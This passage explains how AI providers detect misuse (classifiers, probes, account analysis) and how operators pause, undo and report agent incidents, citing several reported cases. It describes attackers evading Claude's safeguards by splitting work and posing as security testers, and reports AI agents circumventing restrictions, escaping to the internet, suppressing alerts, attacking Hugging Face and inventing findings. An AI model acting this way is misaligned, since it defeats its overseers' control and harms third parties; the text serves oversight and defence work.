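| Group of accounts | Shared cards, addresses or wording | People who share nothing visible or use several services | Ten new customers with one delivery address |

Attackers already exploit the gaps at the first two levels. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building tools to spy on people. Claude's safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work into small, ordinary-looking tasks across several sessions.

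Misuse may not be visible even in a complete session. A Chinese company used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps, while telling customers that everyone there was human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and according to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception.

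The refund shop and the model's developer also see different evidence. The developer can compare the shop's traffic with that of its other customers, but it can't tell whether a kettle lid was cracked. The shop can ask for the kettle back and check.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

To detect misuse in individual requests, developers mostly use classifiers trained to recognise harmful text. An input classifier checks the request, an output classifier checks the answer, and an exchange classifier checks both together. Checking both helps when a request is vague and only the answer shows that it is harmful. The classifier gives each text a score, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more honest users.

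*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Claude, or about 19 more refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) makes the check cheaper with a *linear probe*, which reads numbers that the protected model calculates internally while it works. In its simplest form,

score = w · h + b

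where h is the list of internal numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe needs little extra computing because the model has already produced h. It resisted attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining probes with separate classifiers gave better protection at a lower cost.

For these comparisons, the researchers set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They chose that rate, and the earlier 0.38% was an increase measured on different conversations, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show a fall.

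### Why most alarms are wrong

Suppose 100 out of a million sessions are malicious, and a monitor detects 95% of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, it raises about 1,095 alarms, of which about 9% are correct.

A second review can remove many false alarms. Suppose a stronger model rereads every flagged session, confirms 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones.

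| Stage | Malicious sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Second review, 2% wrongly confirmed | 86 | 20 | 81% |
| Second review, 20% wrongly confirmed | 86 | 200 | 30% |

At ten minutes per case, people would need about 183 hours to check all the alarms from the first monitor and 18 hours to check those left after a good second review. But adding the second review means nine more malicious sessions go undetected.

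The 2% is probably too optimistic, because many of the harmless sessions that reach the second review will come from security testers and scientists whose work closely resembles an attack. If the second model wrongly confirms 20% of these harmless sessions, precision is only 30%, and the remaining cases take about 48 hours.

### Adding up evidence from one account

Several weak alarms on one account can be better evidence than a single strong one. If an attacker disguises the work so well that each session has only a 20% chance of triggering an alarm, the account still has a 99.9% chance of triggering at least three alarms over 50 sessions. A harmless account with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per session has about a one in 53,000 chance of triggering that many.

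That second figure assumes that false alarms are independent, but a professional security tester's aren't, because her sessions look suspicious every day. Her account may trigger alarms as quickly as the attacker's. Someone has to check what she is doing, and reading 50 long sessions takes a long time.

In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a way to reduce how much reviewers have to read. They use it to monitor Claude's computer use feature, which Anthropic launched in October 2024 to let the model operate a computer. A model first summarises each interaction, and then a model summarises the summaries. If an account has 200 sessions of 5,000 tokens each, the first step reduces a million tokens to 20,000, at 100 tokens per summary, and the second can reduce those to a page. A reviewer might see from that page that someone is running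 hundreds of fake profiles, although each session contains only ordinary clicks.

The method mainly saves people's time, because a model still has to read the full million tokens once. As with compaction, a detail left out of the first summary is also missing from the page, so the reviewer should open the original sessions before banning anyone. Sumers and colleagues call it early research with room to improve.

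Anthropic's Clio studies many users at once while protecting their privacy. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, the system groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts see the groups but not the conversations, and the system leaves out very small groups to protect individuals. Clio can therefore reveal a new kind of spam from hundreds of accounts, but it is less suited to finding one spy because leaving out small groups also hides rare misuse.

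### Pools of accounts and stolen keys

An attacker can keep each account inconspicuous by spreading requests across many accounts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, so each sent fewer than six requests a day on average. Anthropic says Moonshot saved some of the answers to train its own models, a practice called *distillation*.

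To find such networks, Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in data about the accounts and tries to trace a whole pool to one organisation. Even then, banning the pool may only move the traffic to another. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the requests continued through a second pool. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so users who share a network don't necessarily belong to the same organisation.

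OpenAI faces the same problem and takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for trying to copy its models, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI has also made the copying harder, which helps even when it can't identify the accounts. In its own test, automated attacks recovered a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026.

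Stolen accounts pose a different problem because the suspicious activity appears under an honest customer's name. One activist hacker used only stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a company's software to the developer, for a month. The hacker's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the rightful owners' requests.

If somebody stole the refund shop's key, the developer might ban the shop. The shop can detect the theft before that happens by monitoring how the key is used. If an account that normally handles 286 refund requests a day starts writing software at night, the key may have been stolen. The shop should also be able to replace the key without stopping the agent.

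### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the narrower levels failed. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

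The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the operation into technical tasks for separate Claude agents, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The activity eventually drew attention because it was sustained. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests at a rate of several per second, which no person could have done by hand. A group that spread out its requests might have escaped notice for longer.

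Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended, using Claude extensively to analyse the data. It banned accounts as it found them, informed affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Immediate bans limit the damage but also warn the attackers while the investigation is still under way. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

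Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Outside security researchers objected that they could verify very little of this. The report names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, which other companies could look for in their own records. It also doesn't set out the evidence for blaming a Chinese state group. The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because the report doesn't define it. In the report's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to six hours and a person for 2 to 20 minutes, so the human share of the time would be closer to 5%.

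Anthropic was in a good position to see how the group used Claude, so its account of the requests and the bans deserves some trust. The attribution and the degree of autonomy are less certain, and Anthropic has an interest in how capable Claude appears because it sells the model. Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check, because it includes technical indicators for several groups and points to a Microsoft report on methods that one of them used.

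### Newer misuse reports

That report covers operations Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says the method it first saw in GTG-1002 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigates, including individuals. A monitor should therefore not treat users with little technical skill as harmless. Anthropic (2026) similarly questioned whether technical sophistication is a good measure of risk, based on 832 accounts it had banned over one year for malicious cyber activity.

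OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 shows how much an investigation can depend on what attackers happen to reveal. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and that these reports helped expose them. In them, the operators described tricking schools in Peru into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and a Peruvian news outlet had reported on one of the events.

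However, such reports are unreliable evidence. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that OpenAI couldn't confirm all the claims. The operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for but hadn't been involved in.

The Iranian campaign was harder to recognise from individual requests, because it used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors, as many freelance journalists do. The deception was in attributing the articles to seven invented authors. Nearly 100 of these articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026.

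A provider also sees only part of most operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. Providers can get a fuller view by sharing what they find, as Anthropic did with the other companies whose models the dating apps used.

These reports can't show how common misuse is or how much of it providers detect. Companies can't describe the cases they missed, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases.

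### The cost to honest users

Each wider level of detection requires more information about more people. A classifier can check a request and then discard it, but an investigator comparing accounts needs months of activity, along with network addresses and payment details. If 0.1% of harmless sessions trigger a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, someone who has 500 harmless sessions a year has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. A reviewer may then read a conversation about the user's health or debts.

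Investigators also look at people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Some customers avoid such scrutiny through *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't store their text. A hospital may have good reasons to want this, but Anthropic found a platform that used such a service to hide requests made by virus researchers in countries where Claude isn't available. The company concludes that it needs to retain some data to offer advanced biology capabilities safely. Retention would help it recognise misuse across sessions, but would also expose confidential work to the provider and to anyone who gained access to its records.

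Wrongful blocking affects some professions far more than others. Suppose that 2,000 of a million sessions are legitimate security work and that these account for 800 of the 1,000 false alarms. If the provider blocked every flagged session, it would block 40% of legitimate security sessions but only 0.02% of other sessions. Reporting only the overall rate of 0.1% would hide this difference.

In biology, even an expert may be unable to tell from a request whether it should be blocked. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus. The work could contribute to vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further partly because of a detail about the applicant, who planned to do the research at a military institute.

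### Verified access

Under *verified access*, a user proves who they are, where they work and why they need a restricted capability. The provider then allows requests that it would block for others.

Anthropic argues for this approach after finding two research programmes on toxins that its biology classifier had largely let through. The classifier guards against known biological weapons, but this research concerned new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in such fields. The company already requires some accounts that show signs of abuse, such as illegal resale, to verify their identity, and bans those that fail.

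Verification can also make alarms more useful. Suppose the provider verifies the security testers who cause 720 of the 1,000 false alarms and moves verified users' alarms to a separate, lighter review. If five of the 95 detected malicious sessions come from people who passed verification dishonestly, the main reviewers receive 90 correct alarms and 280 false ones. Their precision rises from 9% to 24%, but those five malicious sessions receive less scrutiny.

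A professional record doesn't guarantee good intentions. The extortionist who claimed to have earned bug bounties might have used them as proof of legitimate work. One member of another group that broke into companies' systems had been an intern at a security company. But an honest student or independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them.

Criminals also have a reason to steal access they can't obtain themselves. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days because it wanted to use an unreleased Claude model. The group failed, but the attempt shows why providers should keep monitoring verified accounts and limit each one to the capabilities its user's work requires.

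### Models that no provider can watch

None of these measures covers an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The user needs no account, so a provider has nothing to log or ban. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so when Anthropic banned the consultant, it ended Claude's help with the design but couldn't switch off the system.

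Strong safeguards may also lead users to switch to other models. Anthropic says that employees of the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Safeguards still help if the alternative is less capable, but this benefit shrinks as freely available models improve.

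Many attackers already prefer models with few restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports on an FBI alert about ARTEX, a free program for running AI agents that criminals have used in break-ins since at least August 2026. ARTEX works with models from various companies. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese ones, particularly DeepSeek's Flash models, because they were cheap, capable enough and had no noticeable restrictions when users presented an attack as a security test. Attackers who use such a model leave records with its provider unless they run a downloaded copy.

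The targets can still detect the attack. In October and November 2026, Amazon used decoy systems to record ARTEX agents at work. Decoys have no legitimate users, so any activity on them is suspicious, whatever model is behind it. Similarly, a fraudster can write false claims with a model on a private laptop, but the refunds must still go to a payment card, and the shop can see when several claims request refunds to the same card.

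## From alarm to action: pausing, undoing and returning to service

At six on a Friday evening, a monitor reports that the refund agent is approving every request. The database team renamed the delivery field that afternoon, but the clerk on duty doesn't know this, and she has no permission to stop the agent. She writes to the manager, who reads the message at nine on Monday. By then the agent has paid about €10,900 in undeserved refunds, even with the daily cap of €10,000.

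The monitor worked, but the shop had no rule for judging how serious the alarm was, nobody on duty who could act on it, and no switch that anyone had tested. A severity scale specifies in advance who acts on an alarm and how soon.

| Severity | Example | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent looks up the same order five times | The scaffold | During the run |
| Medium | The agent refunds one worn pan | A clerk | One working day |
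| High | The agent pays one undeserved refund after another | Whoever is on duty | 30 minutes |
| Critical | Money leaves the account without any run | Whoever is on duty | At once |

The severity scale should measure how much harm could occur before someone acts. By six on Friday the agent may have paid only a dozen wrong refunds, but the loss grows every hour. If nobody answers a high or critical alarm in time, the scaffold should pause payments automatically.

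The person on duty doesn't need to be certain. Let p be the chance that the alarm is correct, L the loss that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of the pause. Pausing is worthwhile if

p > C / L

Two more hours of this fault would cost the shop about €380. A two-hour pause delays about 24 requests, which costs about €48 if the shop values each delay at €2. The clerk should therefore pause payments if at least one in eight such alarms is correct. Restarting needs better evidence, so that decision should belong to someone who knows what went wrong and has checked the repair.

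The shop should test the switch on the live system during a quiet hour and measure how long payments continue afterwards. The test has to include helper agents and scheduled jobs, because they may keep running after the main loop has stopped. The agent must also not be able to reach the alarm or the switch. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

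### From a reminder to a shutdown

The mildest response is to correct the agent. The scaffold adds a reminder to the record, as Meta's Wink does, and checks whether the agent follows it. Correction suits work that the agent can still change, such as a draft reply.

When the facts are unclear, the scaffold can ask the user. If a customer wrote "the lid is broken", it can ask her whether the lid arrived that way. The run waits for her answer, and the scaffold must not treat silence as a yes. A fraudster will repeat his story when asked, so the scaffold should send suspicions about a customer to a clerk.

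A pause stops new tool calls but keeps the record, so someone can examine the case and let the agent continue. It can't stop a payment that the payment service is already processing.

When the shop withdraws the agent's key, the payment service rejects every request that uses it, including requests from a thief who has copied it. Every run that uses the key also fails immediately. Some services issue temporary passes that stay valid after the main key is withdrawn, so a thief with a one-hour pass may have access for up to another hour. If the shop uses separate keys for reading orders and paying refunds, it can block payments while the agent continues to answer questions.

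Returning to an earlier version helps if a new release caused the fault. The shop has to restore the model, instructions, tools and memory together, because the old instructions won't stop the agent from copying wrong notes from the new memory. An earlier version wouldn't help with the renamed field, because it also looks for the old name.

A full shutdown sends every request to the clerks. At 286 requests a day and ten minutes each, this would take almost 48 hours of work a day, or six full-time clerks. The shop therefore needs a plan for shutdowns, such as a form that collects claims and tells customers when to expect an answer.

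### Why a checkpoint doesn't bring money back

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a run from which the scaffold can continue later. Suppose the scaffold saves one after the agent finds the 30-day rule for the kettle. The agent then refunds €39, and the scaffold crashes before the reply. Restoring the checkpoint removes the refund from the record, but the €39 is still on its way to the customer. The agent sees no refund in the record, so it issues another.

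Restoring the order database from a backup can make this worse. The order then shows no earlier refund, so the permission check allows the second payment too.

To reverse an effect outside the run, the shop needs a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one as far as possible.

| What the agent did | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Saved a wrong note | Delete it and the notes that descend from it | Decisions based on those notes |
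| Ordered a refund that is still on hold | Cancel it | A broken promise to the customer |
| Paid a refund | Ask the customer to return the money | She may refuse |
| Sent a wrong message | Send a correction | She has read the first message |

In database engineering, a *saga* is a series of steps, each with a compensating action that can undo it. If a step fails, the software undoes the completed steps, starting with the most recent. The agent should leave the step that is hardest to undo until last.

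Often the shop wants to finish a run rather than reverse it. A *resumable run* keeps a log outside the checkpoint, in three steps.

1. Before the payment, the scaffold writes "refund €39, started" in the log, with a unique key such as "5127-kettle-refund".
2. It sends the payment request with this key. The payment service treats two requests with the same key as one.
3. When the confirmation arrives, the scaffold changes the entry to "done".

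After a crash, the scaffold reads the log. If the refund is marked "done", the agent continues with the reply. If it is only marked "started", the scaffold checks with the payment service whether a payment with that key went through, and resends the request only if it didn't.

The key should come from the request and its purpose. If it came from the step number, an agent that looked up the order again after the crash might reach the refund at step 4 instead of step 3, and the new key would allow a second payment. The scaffold should also reread the order before the run continues, because a clerk may have paid the customer by hand during a long pause.

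### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing a much more capable agent and returning it to service. The model could work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around it.

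In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only in Slack, the company's chat program. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model did so. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already copied the method, and several later records cite it. Closing the posting was a compensating action, but it couldn't make the method secret again.

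OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed such behaviour. The company paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests. Models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in later use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions in long runs, because its models had become worse at this as runs got longer.
- It built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory instead of single actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm is false.
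- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the agent had done.

Letting the user decide whether to continue is practical, but a user who wants the result has a reason to go ahead. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers let even clearly dangerous commands through.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the same action in the replay. One missed action was a command to end every process that the model was allowed to stop on a machine. It did no harm because it timed out, but it might deserve a higher rating on a scale that measures potential harm.

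OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. It also kept adjusting the monitor, which had interrupted users too often at first. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and the lack of serious cases is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught any that occurred. The sequence is still sensible, and a shop can copy it by adding each wrong refund to its test set before returning the agent to service.

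### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and its accompanying technical report show how many chances the company had to stop the agents earlier.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | One team saw this, but there was no early response |
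| 27 June | A security alert led to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation needn't stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline and withdrew credentials; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
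| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | They began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | They informed Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI took nine days from its start to identify its own agents as the attackers. Hugging Face had noticed first. OpenAI might have taken longer to find the link without the alert of 19 July, which concerned separate activity inside the company.

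OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. The company had also left out safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the models' full abilities. In a later replay, an expanded monitoring system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was a favourable test because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident.

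An earlier alarm might not have been enough. On 27 June, staff had traced an alert to the right evaluation, but they let the evaluation continue. On 5 July they repaired the service, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Rebuilding the service erased the board, and by 8 July agents had made a new one.

The evaluation also gave agents little reason to stop. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

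Shutting the agents down took longer than finding them. By 23 July, OpenAI had stopped all known work with this family of models and locked their weights, the stored numbers that make up a model. Six days later, it found and stopped another version that was still in use. An operator needs a list of every running copy to be sure that a shutdown is complete.

OpenAI has since connected its monitors to alerts that call staff at any hour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

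METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms much of what the agents did, including that about 1,200 of them used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside METR's scope, so the company's account is the only source for when its staff noticed something and why they did not act.

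### A faster response in September

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet during training. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI was more careful this time than in July, when evaluations resumed two days after a serious alert. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI first had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and wrong settings, some of which allowed internet access. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, now without internet access.

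One fast response doesn't show how often the monitoring would succeed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

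OpenAI has continued to add controls. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a reviewing model that checks frontier training runs and internal coding agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent compacts its context. The company wants these checks to be at most 30 minutes apart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release.

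### Who has to report an incident

Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports, sets out how the company will investigate and disclose such cases. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes as well, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a shorter first report would have to give the public the basic facts.

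The law requires reports only for certain systems and certain kinds of harm.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
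| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines are upper limits, and a provider must report as soon as it establishes a probable link between its system and the harm. A serious incident under the Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The reporting duty in Article 73, like the monitoring duty in Article 72, will probably have little effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

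The refund agent probably falls under none of these laws. But once Article 26 applies in December 2027, if the shop's agent for job applications systematically rejected women, the shop would have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Data protection law matters more for the refund agent. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop may have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

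Even a spectacular incident can be hard to fit into these definitions. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so a duty to report it would probably depend on the deception clause.

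On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and that every major AI developer faces the same problem. The state wants a court to order changes to the company's practices and, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it can prove. No court has yet ruled on the claims.
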